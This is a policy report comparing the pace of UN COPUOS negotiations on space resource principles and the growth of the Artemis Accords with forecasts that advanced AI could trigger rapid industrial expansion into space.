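# The pace of UN space resources negotiations compared with AI timelines

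## What space law says about mining, and what AI forecasters expect

Space mining means taking materials such as water ice, metals and soil from the Moon, asteroids and other bodies. Nobody yet does it on any scale, and the main treaty on outer space, which dates from 1967, has no rules written for it. In Vienna, a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is due to finish a set of non-binding principles in 2027. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI to set off very fast industrial growth, on Earth and then in space, within years or a few decades. It is an open question whether states could have binding rules in force before large-scale extraction becomes possible.

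### Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty

Space law is based on the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Four of its seventeen articles matter most for mining.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, with free access to every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also requires them to do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". A country with no space programme can cite that requirement against a mining company that relies on the freedom of use, but the article contains no formula for sharing benefits.

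Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of any part of space, including the Moon and asteroids, by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way.

Article VI of the treaty makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by that state, but each government sets its own conditions for granting permission.

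Article IX obliges states to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. If a state has reason to believe that a planned activity could cause harmful interference with the activities of others, it must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears such interference from another state's plans may ask for consultation. The law chapter *Space Mining*, from Cambridge University Press, points out that Article IX sets no level of care and does not specify whether a state must change its plans after consulting.

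Suppose a company from country A wants to dig ice from a permanently dark crater floor near the Moon's south pole, while country B runs instruments on the sunlit rim. Under Article VI, A has to license the company and continually supervise it. Article II stops A from claiming the crater, and Article I keeps the crater open to B. If A has reason to think that dust will spoil B's measurements, it has to consult B before the digging starts, but may well then be free to let the company dig anyway. The treaty sets no tonnage limit or royalty, has no procedure for two companies that want the same ice, and leaves unclear who owns the ice once it is extracted.

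### Who owns what a miner takes

In 1979, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a Senate committee that the ban in Article II covers natural resources only while they are "in place" and does not limit ownership of resources that someone has removed. American governments have kept to that position since.

Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ban's purpose. Su argues that the ban was meant to prevent conflict over competing territorial claims, so it does not cover exploiting resources. Su would still forbid anyone from claiming a deposit before extracting it, and compares this to fishing on the high seas, where the freedom to fish would mean nothing if a state could own the fish still in the water.

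On the stricter reading, the ban on appropriation also covers material once it has been extracted. The reasoning is roughly that a state cannot grant title to something it may not own itself, and that Article II rules out appropriation through use as well as through claims of sovereignty. The drafting history gives this some support. In August 1966 a Belgian delegate observed that several delegations took "non-appropriation" to cover private property titles as well as sovereignty, and apparently no one contradicted this. Indonesia told COPUOS in 2021 that non-appropriation, along with the idea that space is the common heritage of humankind, applies to the exploitation of space resources. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, called attempts to "privatize the Moon" illegal. His remark does not quite answer the American argument, because someone can oppose private ownership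 of the Moon and still accept private ownership of ice extracted from it.

To decide between the readings, *Space Mining* works through the customary rules for interpreting treaties in their proper order:

- **Ordinary meaning.** "National appropriation" has none, since the term appears nowhere else in international law or in everyday speech.
- **Context.** Articles VI and IX and the preamble contain nothing on property rights.
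- **Object and purpose.** The treaty aims at peace and cooperation, which property rights might help or harm depending on the circumstances.
- **Later agreement.** The Moon Agreement of 1979 put off the detailed rules on exploitation, which suggests that the parties had not agreed.
- **Later practice.** There is little of it, because nobody has mined. Four states had passed laws in favour of private ownership when the chapter appeared, and four cannot establish the agreement of a treaty's 110 parties.

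The rules allow a look at the negotiating record only after that. In its most telling exchange, in July 1966, the French delegate asked what "use" of a celestial body meant, and whether it included exploitation, such as extracting minerals from the Moon, which he found hard to imagine at the time. The Soviet delegate answered that no human activity on the Moon could justify national appropriation. He added that a treaty could deal only with the problems of its own day, and that "it would be unwise to look too far ahead".

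The chapter concludes that the treaty does not settle who owns extracted resources, that its drafters meant to leave the matter until mining was a real prospect, and that the American position is "at least tenable". This seems the best account of the evidence. The Belgian remark is the strongest evidence against it, but one delegate's note of what others had assumed is weak support for a rule that the text does not contain. Licensing mining therefore does not clearly break the treaty, though states that object are not clearly wrong either. SRI (2025), an observer body at COPUOS, was still asking the working group in October 2025 to put in writing that extraction is not appropriation, because investors need the certainty.

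### Binding rules and non-binding instruments

A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to follow. The duty can come from a treaty in force for that state or from customary international law, which arises when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. A non-binding instrument is a text that states endorse without taking on legal obligations.

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration of legal principles for outer space, which included a sentence against national appropriation. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty repeats that sentence almost word for word. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, making the ban binding on the states that had ratified the treaty.

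The wording of a text is therefore a poor guide to its legal force. The working group's July 2025 draft, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed), uses "shall" throughout, as a treaty would. Yet its preamble includes a clause under which the principles "do not create any legally binding rights or obligations". The clause was in square brackets, meaning it was still under negotiation, but nobody involved seems to expect a treaty from this round. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) also describes the principles as non-binding, but suggests they may turn out to be the foundations of international law on the subject.

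In April 2026, Steven Freeland, who chairs the group, told delegates at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that the group aims to reach consensus by 2027. If it succeeds, the result will be comparable in legal force to the 1963 declaration. A binding rule would need a further step.

### From automated research to industry in space

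The technical timeline depends on a chain of causes that begins well outside space mining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the whole chain.

The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year because there are only so many people to train. The amount of research AI systems could do multiplies many times over each year, as companies add computer chips and make their models cheaper to run. This has little effect on the total while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, and does as much of it as humans do, the total begins to grow at roughly the AI rate.

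More research should then speed up technological progress, though with diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In a simple growth model by MacAskill and Moorhouse that includes both effects, research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years, or slightly less than one doubling a year, to fit a century of technological progress into that decade.

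Research requires experiments as well as thinking, and more assistants, however brilliant, would not shorten a drug trial or give a laboratory more microscopes. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and allow for a further tenfold increase in effort to compensate. They also argue that abundant thinking would improve the choice of experiments, and that fields which need few experiments could advance quickly. They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The tenfold allowance is an assumption, however, and the same model predicts slower progress if experiments are a tighter constraint.

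The next step is an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast because AI and robots can build more robots and factories with little human labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains that production today is limited by the supply of workers. An economy can make more machines but not more workers, and there is little point in building a factory that nobody can staff. That is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If AI-controlled robots could do the physical work, factories could make their own workers. Output could then go back into building capacity, and growth would compound. Binder uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

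Binder's calculation assumes 2017 production methods and no new science, so the industrial step can go ahead even if the technology explosion falls short. But it requires AI that can do the work people do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to that, although they were already producing original proofs of open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

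The last step in the argument, from industrial growth to expansion into space, is less straightforward than it appears, because a shortage of metal on Earth will not force a growing industry to go there. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that material shortages would soon stop the growth.

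The stronger reasons to leave Earth are energy and heat. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an industry that wants much more sunlight has to collect it elsewhere. Generating the energy on the ground is limited by the heat it releases. In one example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even without greenhouse gases. Falling launch costs and better robots would make it cheaper to work in space. Much of the material mined in space would presumably stay there, because using it there avoids lifting material from Earth. Current plans concentrate on making rocket fuel from lunar ice for the same reason.

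Rivalry could speed up the process. A state or company that reached these resources first might turn a brief technological lead into a lasting material one without attacking anybody. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want international agreements in place well beforehand. They argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if taking the resources exclusively clearly violated international law. An outright claim to the Moon would violate Article II, but it is much less clear whether a company that kept mining without claiming territory would also violate it.

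### What counts as large-scale extraction

In this report, large-scale extraction means mining and processing at least about a million tonnes of material a year off Earth. This is a working threshold with no legal standing. It equals about 2,700 tonnes a day, the output of an ordinary quarry on Earth. Doing this in space would require power plants, processing equipment and a fleet of machines that work for years with little human help.

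Collecting a few kilograms in a demonstration is different from running a mine, even if a company then sells what it collected. In 2020 NASA signed contracts with four companies to buy small amounts of lunar soil, which the companies would not have to bring back to Earth. According to *Space Mining*, the stated purpose was to create legal practice in support of the American reading of Article II. Collecting a few kilograms is enough for that purpose, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can run a mine.

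Extraction must double thirty times to grow from one kilogram a year to a million tonnes a year, but only ten times if it starts at a thousand tonnes a year. Any estimate of when it will cross the threshold therefore depends on how much equipment the first operators send up and how fast that equipment can multiply.

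## The case for rules made at the United Nations

Nobody mines at anything near that scale yet, and the states that want universal rules think now is the time to agree on them. They want the rules to come from COPUOS, which the UN set up in 1958, a year after the first satellite. It has 110 member states, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026). The committee adopts a text only if none of them objects.

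### Why many states want one set of rules

The legal argument starts from Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. If all states are free to use space, a rule about who may take its resources affects all of them, and a few states cannot settle it for the rest. South Africa's delegate made this point at the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate accepted that national laws and bilateral deals can regulate a country's own companies, but added that they "cannot by themselves settle questions that remain contested at the multilateral level".

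For this reason, Brazil has held back detailed domestic rules on space resource activities, which its new space law allows for. Its delegate told the same session that Brazil would not write such rules without a broad international understanding. A year earlier, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*, Brazil had said that national initiatives were no substitute for rules, preferably legally binding, that all states negotiate and recognise.

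Mining companies also have an interest in international rules. A company that sells lunar ice to foreign customers needs other governments to accept that it had the right to sell the ice, and a licence from its own government cannot guarantee that. Greece told the April 2026 session that a solid international framework would reduce the legal risk to investors, and France expected it to give public and private operators "legal security and predictability".

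States that cannot yet mine have a further reason to prefer negotiating at COPUOS in Vienna, because only the few that can mine will create the practice behind any customary law on lunar ice. Panama's delegate pointed out that this practice is already taking shape. A country without a lander can influence the law mainly by speaking, and at COPUOS its agreement counts for as much as that of the United States. The Maldives, which joined the committee in 2026, cited the BBNJ Agreement, the UN agreement on marine life beyond national waters, as a precedent. In the Maldives' view, it proved that states can conclude an instrument for a global commons "in our lifetime", with real participation by countries that operate nothing there.

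Supporters also point to the committee's record. The 1963 declaration became the core of the 1967 treaty, and later non-binding texts have influenced national law. Canada reminded delegates of a 2013 General Assembly resolution, drafted in the Legal Subcommittee, that recommends what national space laws should contain. The Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS* describes how principles usually become guidelines and best practices, and then national rules, with less room for interpretation at each stage. Mexico expects the same of the draft principles, which its delegate called significant progress and a possible basis "for the future development of specific rules".

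COPUOS also produced the Moon Agreement of 1979, which most states never joined, as Canada's delegate noted. Governments can agree on a text by consensus and then not join it, so the 1963 precedent shows only that negotiating through COPUOS can work.

### Five tasks and a five-year plan

COPUOS agreed the working group's mandate in 2021. The text is on a web page of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which serves as the committee's secretariat. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group has to:

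- (a) collect information on space resource activities, including the technology and current practice;
- (b) study the existing law, above all the Outer Space Treaty;
- (c) assess the benefits of developing the framework further, including through "additional international governance instruments";
- (d) develop a set of initial recommended principles, for the committee to agree by consensus and the General Assembly possibly to adopt;
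- (e) identify further work and recommend next steps, which may include "potential rules and/or norms", also on benefit-sharing.

None of these contains the word "binding". Task (c) allows for a treaty, but the group only has to assess whether one would help. Only task (d) produces a text for states to follow.

In 2022 the members agreed on a plan for the following five years. The group has kept to it fairly well:

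| Year | What the plan called for | What the group did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Agree the plan and start gathering information | Agreed the plan and invited submissions from states |
| 2023 | Summarise states' views, begin discussing existing law, arrange a conference | Published a first summary and called online meetings |
| 2024 | Hold the conference and assess the case for a further framework | Held the conference and an expert meeting in Luxembourg, and asked its leaders for a first draft |
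| 2025 | Exchange views on possible principles | Began negotiating on a written draft in the spring, with new versions in July, October and December |
| 2026 | Have the chair and vice-chair draft principles, and discuss next steps | Revised the text in April and consolidated it in September |
| 2027 | Finalise the principles and adopt a final report | Legal Subcommittee session due in April |

The working group began drafting a year early. Its plan was for the chair and vice-chair to write a draft in 2026. In July 2024, in a circular from UNOOSA (2024), they announced a draft for March 2025 and asked for contributions by November 2024. They delivered it on time, so the group has not been slow by its own schedule. But that schedule allowed six years from mandate to finished principles, and the principles will have no legal force.

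### From the first draft to the September 2026 text

When Salmeri interviewed the group's leaders in 2021, the Polish ambassador Andrzej Misztal was chair and Freeland, an Australian law professor, was vice-chair. Misztal died in early 2025, and Freeland wrote the first draft alone before succeeding him. Ayman Mahmoud Mohamed Ahmed of Egypt became vice-chair.

Freeland divided the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) into two parts. The first part had a preamble and ten principles on which he saw a common understanding "in general terms". The principles cover compliance with international law, free access and non-appropriation, peaceful purposes, safety, the environment, scientific research, data-sharing, consultation, responsibility for companies, and later review. The second part had proposals that some delegations wanted and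 others did not, which he included for "inclusivity, openness and transparency". This arrangement let the group start work on the easier text without rejecting the disputed proposals.

Even the easier text took time. The working papers from the May 2025 session show changes to the headings and the preamble. The July version by Freeland and Ahmed added new principles, which individual members had submitted but the group had not yet discussed in detail. Further versions followed on 15 October and 17 December.

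At the April 2026 session, the group held four formal and four informal meetings. It also met informally before the session, on 13 and 14 April, and planned another informal meeting after it, on 24 April. According to Freeland's report in the United Nations transcript, the group works through the preamble first, then the definitions, then each principle in order. The members agreed to hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September 2026, before the next annual session, and confirmed the aim of consensus by 2027. In April, Austria's delegate still saw "many open questions, many brackets, many options" in the text and urged the chairs to be bold in revising it.

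They seem to have taken the advice. The group published a consolidated draft for its September meeting, and Ünüvar reports that Freeland had selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives. The cleaner text is easier to negotiate, but members have not necessarily dropped the alternatives he removed, since the draft is the chair's and any state can ask for its wording to be restored.

### Whether extraction is appropriation

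The first part of the March 2025 draft repeats Article II's ban on national appropriation almost word for word and adds that nothing in the principles authorises it. Every member can accept this because it leaves open whether digging up ice and selling it counts as appropriation.

States that favour mining want an answer on whether extraction counts as appropriation. Freeland put one in the second part as a possible Principle 2(E), under which extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Optional wording in brackets would extend the sentence to the use of resources, or make it subject to the ban on national appropriation. The July draft kept the sentence in the second part. In October 2025, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) discussed four proposals on which there was no common understanding,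 including this one.

Principle 2(E) would settle less than both sides seem to assume. The word "inherently" leaves room to argue that some extraction is appropriation, for instance when one operator takes over the only good deposit in a region. The sentence also does not give anyone title to what they dig up. It would still record that the members of COPUOS do not regard mining as unlawful in itself.

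The United States restated its long-held position in April 2026 and based the right to remove resources on the freedom of use in Article I. Canada likewise reasoned that the use of outer space is open to everyone and includes using its resources.

Russia's delegate told the session that space resources are an integral part of outer space, so every rule that applies to outer space applies to them too. A bracketed line in the preamble of the July 2025 draft says the same. Accepting that line would strengthen the stricter reading of Article II, under which the ban on appropriation still covers ice that a company has extracted. Russia also objected to "security zones" around mining sites and to national laws that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals. It warned that such laws could later make agreement difficult or even impossible.

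China has been more reserved. It said it had sent the group a paper with new wording on how to balance the freedom to use resources against non-appropriation, and it praised the text as increasingly balanced. Its April statement does not reject extraction as such. The two largest critics of the American approach therefore hold different positions, which may give Freeland room for a compromise.

Several developing states worry more about who gets there first than about the legal label. Colombia warned of "de facto appropriation" by whoever has the greatest capacity. Chile feared that safety zones would exclude others in practice, and suggested that any zone be temporary and non-exclusive.

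The definition of space resources is also unsettled, and it could matter as much as Principle 2(E) for an industrial explosion. The drafts cover minerals, water, ice and gases, and a bracketed phrase excludes satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. Russia wants a broader definition that includes orbits and energy. Under the narrower definition, the principles would apply to a mine on the Moon but not to collecting sunlight, although energy is one of the stronger reasons for a growing industry to leave Earth.

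### Sharing the benefits

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that speaks at the UN together with China, insisted in April 2026 that developing countries must not be excluded from the benefits of space exploration. It also raised the possibility of an international instrument to guide commercial activities. Indonesia went further and, according to the United Nations transcript, wants regulatory agreements on access and benefits in place before exploration begins. Brazil asked the group to keep all the proposed mechanisms under discussion.

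The drafts offer developing countries little so far. In March 2025 the agreed part had general phrases about activities "for the benefit and interests of all humankind". Rules for sharing benefits between states appeared only in the second part, on a list of subjects that a future review "may include". The same list mentioned transferring technology and handing over a portion of what miners extract. A developing country that wants a share would therefore have to get the list into the principles and then win the share in the review.

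By July one member had proposed a separate principle on international cooperation. Under it, states should promote technology transfer and joint ventures, and explore mechanisms under UN auspices for sharing benefits equitably. By contrast, another member proposed a replacement preamble that restates the group's fifth task, on next steps, in nearly the original words but omits "benefit sharing", which the mandate names.

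In April the United States called it "counterproductive" to discuss sharing resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale. Its argument has some force, because nobody knows what lunar ice will cost to produce or whether it will earn a profit, and a levy set now might be badly wrong. But delay also has a drawback. No government can know for certain whether it will pay into a sharing scheme or receive from it until someone has a mine, but once a few companies have invested heavily, their governments will know exactly what a scheme would cost them.

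Britain insisted that any technology transfer be voluntary. Canada argued that the treaty's phrase "province of all humankind" means that space is open to everyone, while "common heritage of mankind" has a specific meaning under the Moon Agreement and does not apply to most states. On that reading, a country may use space resources but has no claim to a share of someone else's. China took a middle position, asking the group to refine the principle of benefit-sharing and to consider a register of operations.

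### A clause that denies legal effect

Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom proposed the preamble clause stating that the principles create no binding rights or obligations. The United Kingdom also wants "should" instead of "shall" throughout, as in other non-binding COPUOS texts.

The second half of the clause, which has received less attention, states that members do not intend the principles to affect their existing rights and obligations. This wording makes it harder for any state, including the mining states that want 2(E), to cite the principles as evidence of how members now understand the Outer Space Treaty. Without it, an agreed sentence on extraction would be especially useful as such evidence.

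Iran wants the talks to lead to "a comprehensive and legally binding framework". Russia asked for mechanisms to monitor mining and assign liability. One member, unnamed in the July draft, proposed that states consider setting up a special international body to ensure compliance with the law. The United States rejects this approach. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the subcommittee, "We do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues of space activity. It would accept a high-level set of non-binding principles, with the Artemis Accords as a starting point. It plans to draw on its own early mining demonstrations in its proposals.

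Some of the process's European supporters are also content to go step by step. The Netherlands would start with rules for exploring space resources and regulate exploitation as it develops. Britain wants a review mechanism so that the group can leave speculative matters, such as shipping resources back to Earth for sale, until they become economic. This approach is sensible for an industry that grows slowly enough for diplomats to keep up with it. Germany is more impatient and asked for an outcome that goes beyond restating existing law.

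Two provisions in the drafts would restrict large-scale extraction more directly than anything on ownership. Under the one in the first part, states should restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable. Under the other, in the contested second part, they should avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying the celestial body that contains them. Mining a small asteroid until nothing remained would breach the second provision. Neither sets a tonnage limit, and because both use "should" rather than "shall", a government could disregard them without breaking the law.

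### What consensus costs

Consensus gives every member a veto, but countries that are comfortable with the present situation can hold out longer. If the talks fail, states with mining laws can keep issuing licences, while states without a space industry get nothing. Russia, which dislikes the American reading, may also prefer no text to one that includes 2(E).

The usual defence of consensus is that everyone may follow a text that everyone has accepted. Russia told the subcommittee that consensus takes account of the interests of all parties and makes decisions universally applicable. According to Martinez, members remain determined to keep the consensus rule, so majority voting is not a realistic alternative. The International Astronautical Federation's *It's a complicated extraterrestrial world out there*, the abstract of a 2025 keynote, discusses whether consensus still works for space,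 using space resources as a current example.

In 2024 the Legal Subcommittee ended its session without adopting a substantive report. This did little damage to the space resources working group, because its decisions went into an annex to the parent committee's report and Freeland drafted on that basis.

The parent committee's failure in June 2026 was more serious. Martinez reports that COPUOS could not adopt its report either, which left it and its two subcommittees without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, the year the principles are due. Members asked Italy, which chairs the committee, to seek agreement in time for the General Assembly's October session. The working group still met on 24 September and kept the April 2027 session in its plans.

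Part of the trouble in June was a dispute over the term "developing countries". In February the United States had rejected it in another COPUOS body and proposed "countries in special situations" instead. Delegates tried several alternatives, but China and others wanted to keep the original term, and no wording gained consensus. The United States also objects to "sustainable" and would replace it with "responsible and long-term". Both disputes affect the principles. The proposed principle on cooperation refers repeatedly to developing countries, and the group's mandate requires activities to be "safe, sustainable, rational and peaceful".

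The committee's broad membership is what its supporters value most, but adding members makes agreement harder. Six states joined in 2026, and four more have applied. Martinez, whose Secure World Foundation is an observer at the committee, says the new members strengthen its legitimacy, but finds that decisions take longer and that members have to weaken the substance to reach them.

Fewer states take part in the negotiations than belong to COPUOS. Only 84 nations attended in June, so at least 26 members were absent. UNOOSA lists written proposals for the first draft from eighteen states. Mexico was the only Latin American country among them, and none was African. The Group of 77 speaks for many of the absent countries, but a joint statement is a poor substitute for drafting. COPUOS still includes far more states than any group of mining nations, though many of them are not shaping the wording.

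### Fewer meeting days and less interpretation

The UN is short of cash because some governments pay their contributions late or not at all. Jardine (2025) reports in *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* that UNOOSA had to limit itself to core events, such as the COPUOS sessions, and cut staff travel. In 2026 the UN shortened the committee's June session from eight days to seven and limited most statements to three minutes.

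The shortage has also pushed much of the real negotiation into informal meetings held only in English. Some documents for the June session were not available in all the official languages until the last afternoon, shortly before delegates had to decide on the report. The Group of 77 had asked for space resources to be discussed in formal sessions, with enough time and full interpretation. The working group met part of this request by having its September 2026 draft translated into all six UN languages.

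Meetings between sessions are the obvious remedy, but delegates have expressed concern about a "significant reduction" in them for COPUOS working groups in 2025 and 2026 (United Nations, 2025). The space resources group fares better, with up to six meetings before April 2027. Two of its online meetings in 2025 were scheduled for ninety minutes each. If all six are held and are that long, they will total nine hours, and one three-minute statement from each of the 110 members would take five and a half hours.

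Singapore has promised an annual payment towards the committee's work, starting in 2026, which should help with interpreters and documents. The cash shortage looks like a smaller obstacle than the disagreement between the United States and Russia over extraction, which more money would not narrow. But the shortage falls hardest on the small delegations that the UN process is meant to include.

### The most that 2027 can deliver

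For the plan to succeed, the working group must finish its text, then the Legal Subcommittee must accept it, and then COPUOS, all by consensus. The General Assembly may then adopt the principles "as a dedicated resolution or other action". Its Fourth Committee usually discusses space in the autumn, and in 2025 it did so from 29 to 31 October, according to UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025). A resolution is therefore unlikely before the last months of 2027, even if every step stays on schedule.

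Some governments, including France, supported a UN space summit, UNISPACE IV, which would mark the sixtieth anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty in 2027 and could set guidelines on space resources. In June, members did not agree to hold it. The chair proposed deciding later by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline (United Nations, 2026).

Consensus on a short text seems achievable, because most of the first part restates the 1967 treaty and no major power has rejected the exercise. Negotiators would most likely reach it by leaving out 2(E), postponing benefit-sharing to a review and keeping the clause that denies legal effect. Such a text could still be useful, because it would give governments common expectations about notifying others, sharing data and supervising companies, which states could write into their licences. But it would leave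 the ownership of extracted resources as unclear as it is now.

The group would also produce a final report recommending next steps. Canada has suggested guidance on what national mining laws should contain, which would suit states that already have such laws. The group's mandate allows it to recommend negotiating binding rules, but the United States would have to consent. Belgium reminded the subcommittee that the mandate ends in 2027. Extending it would also require consensus among the group's members.

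## The case for the Artemis Accords and national mining laws

The governments that have gone furthest towards space mining do not believe they have to wait for the UN talks in Vienna. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each have a law that lets companies own what they extract. All four also helped to launch the Artemis Accords, a non-binding text on how governments should behave on the Moon and elsewhere in space. They hold that the Outer Space Treaty already permits mining, and that workable rules will come sooner from operating in space than from a negotiation that any of 110 states can block.

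### Why start from practice

The legal part of the argument rests only on the Outer Space Treaty. On the American reading of Article II, which is tenable but contested, the treaty already leaves the regulation of mining to national governments. On that reading, a state that passes a mining law is doing what Article VI requires. Even a government that dislikes mining has some reason to welcome such laws, because a company that mines without a licence may have nobody supervising it.

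The practical argument is that nobody has run a lunar mine, so nobody knows whether dust, radio interference or abandoned machinery will cause the most trouble. Negotiators who try to cover every case in advance will get some of them wrong, and at COPUOS they would need consensus again to correct their mistakes. Space agencies that work near one another can agree on a landing procedure, try it and change it the following year.

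Orbital debris is probably the best precedent for a small group with operating experience agreeing on rules before the UN does. In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a technical group of space agencies, agreed on guidelines for limiting debris. COPUOS adopted its own version in 2007, and many states have since written similar terms into their licences. But the Chinese and Russian agencies belonged to that group, and every operator gains from cleaner orbits, whereas two companies that want the same ice have much less in common.

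The Accords took little time. In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order on space resources. In a statement that SpaceNews published with the order, the government said the United States would seek agreements on using these resources "with like-minded states". Eight governments signed the Accords six months later. By comparison, the UN working group's schedule allows six years for a text of the same legal force.

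### What signatories promise about mining

In Section 10 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), signatories note that using space resources can benefit humankind. They affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and should comply with the Outer Space Treaty. They commit to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction. They intend to use their experience to help develop international rules, including at COPUOS.

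The sentence on appropriation reappears almost word for word in the Vienna drafts as the disputed Principle 2(E). States that want 2(E) are therefore asking COPUOS to accept a sentence that 78 governments have already signed in the Accords. Section 10 has no licensing procedure, royalty or tonnage limit, and, like 2(E), it leaves ownership to national law.

None of this is binding. Section 1 describes the Accords as "a political commitment", and section 13 states that the text is "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires states to register their treaties. Signatories commit to consulting one another periodically, but the Accords create no body to settle disputes and no penalty for breaking a commitment.

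The Accords are also limited in scope. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), an article on SpacePolicyOnline.com, notes that the principles apply only to the civil activities of governments, not to national security or the commercial sector. National space agencies should pass the principles on through contracts to companies acting on their behalf, but the Accords do not apply directly to a company that mines for a private customer with no agency involved. Its government could put the same terms in the company's licence, but has not promised to do so. This is a serious weakness in governing a future industry led by companies.

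The Accords are easy to join by design. A state sends its signature to the US government, which keeps the original text. No accession vote or ratification is required. The chief executive of the UK Space Agency signed for Britain, and NASA's administrator signed for the United States. In many of these countries, a treaty would normally have to go through parliament. The Accords avoid that step, which is part of the reason they could grow so quickly and oblige their signatories to so little.

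Some practice has begun to develop. In September 2025 dozens of signatories met in Sydney, with NASA and the Australian and Emirati space agencies as chairs. The signatories discussed sharing expected launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of their activities, and NASA promised a workshop in 2026 on transparency and data. This work is useful, but five years after the first signatures, governments were still discussing what to tell one another before a landing. Rules that develop through practice therefore depend on the pace of missions.

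### How a safety zone works

The Accords' most practical idea is the safety zone, the area around an operation where normal work or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference" to somebody else. On the Moon that area can be large, because there is no air to slow flying dust. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from the Surveyor 3 probe in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted the probe with dust.

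Under section 11 of the Accords, the government responsible for an operation sets the size of the safety zone using accepted scientific and engineering principles. It notifies the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General, explains the basis for the zone to any signatory that asks, changes the zone as the work changes, and ends it when the operation ends. Other signatories commit to giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside a reasonable zone. All signatories commit to respecting free access to every part of a celestial body, as Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires.

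Supporters present the Accords as a way of carrying out the Outer Space Treaty. Slides on the Accords that UNOOSA published argue that notice and coordination between partners implement Article IX.

In the earlier example, a company from country A wants to dig ice from a crater floor while country B runs instruments on the rim. If both countries have signed the Accords, A should consult B where Article IX requires it and also publish a zone that covers the likely reach of its dust. B can ask how A calculated the zone, and should tell A where its instruments are if it expects the digging to interfere with them. They could then agree on a dust screen or a timetable before digging starts. This arrangement is better than the treaty alone and requires no new law.

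The difficulty comes when B arrives second and also wants the ice. The Accords set no maximum size for a zone and provide no outside judge of what is reasonable. They describe zones as temporary, but a mine may run for decades. A single zone with a radius of five kilometres would cover nearly a quarter of Shackleton, a crater at the lunar south pole that is about 21 kilometres across. B keeps a legal right to enter but has to coordinate with the operator already there, which has a strong incentive to call B a hazard.

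Chile signed the Accords in 2024, and its proposal in Vienna for temporary, non-exclusive zones is close to what signatories have already promised. The remaining disagreement is over who checks the zones, and a government that declares a zone for its own mine is a poor judge of the zone's size.

### From 8 signatories to 78

The number of signatories has risen every year, though not at a steady rate:

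| Year | New signatories | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, from 13 October | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 5 | 14 |
| 2022 | 9 | 23 |
| 2023 | 10 | 33 |
| 2024 | 19 | 52 |
| 2025 | 7 | 59 |
| 2026, to 28 October | 19 | 78 |

The United States signed the Artemis Accords on the first day together with Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, Italy, Luxembourg and the Emirates, and Ukraine followed in November 2020. New signings slowed sharply in 2025 and then recovered. The latest run began on 31 August 2026, when Türkiye's industry minister signed at NASA headquarters in Washington (NASA, 2026). Djibouti followed on 14 September. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino then joined within five days of one another, bringing the total to 76 (Dooren, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*, 2026).

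On 19 October, Uzbekistan became the seventh country in seven weeks to sign the Artemis Accords, and the 77th overall, at a signing in Samarkand (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Vietnam followed on 28 October as the 78th and most recent signatory (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026).

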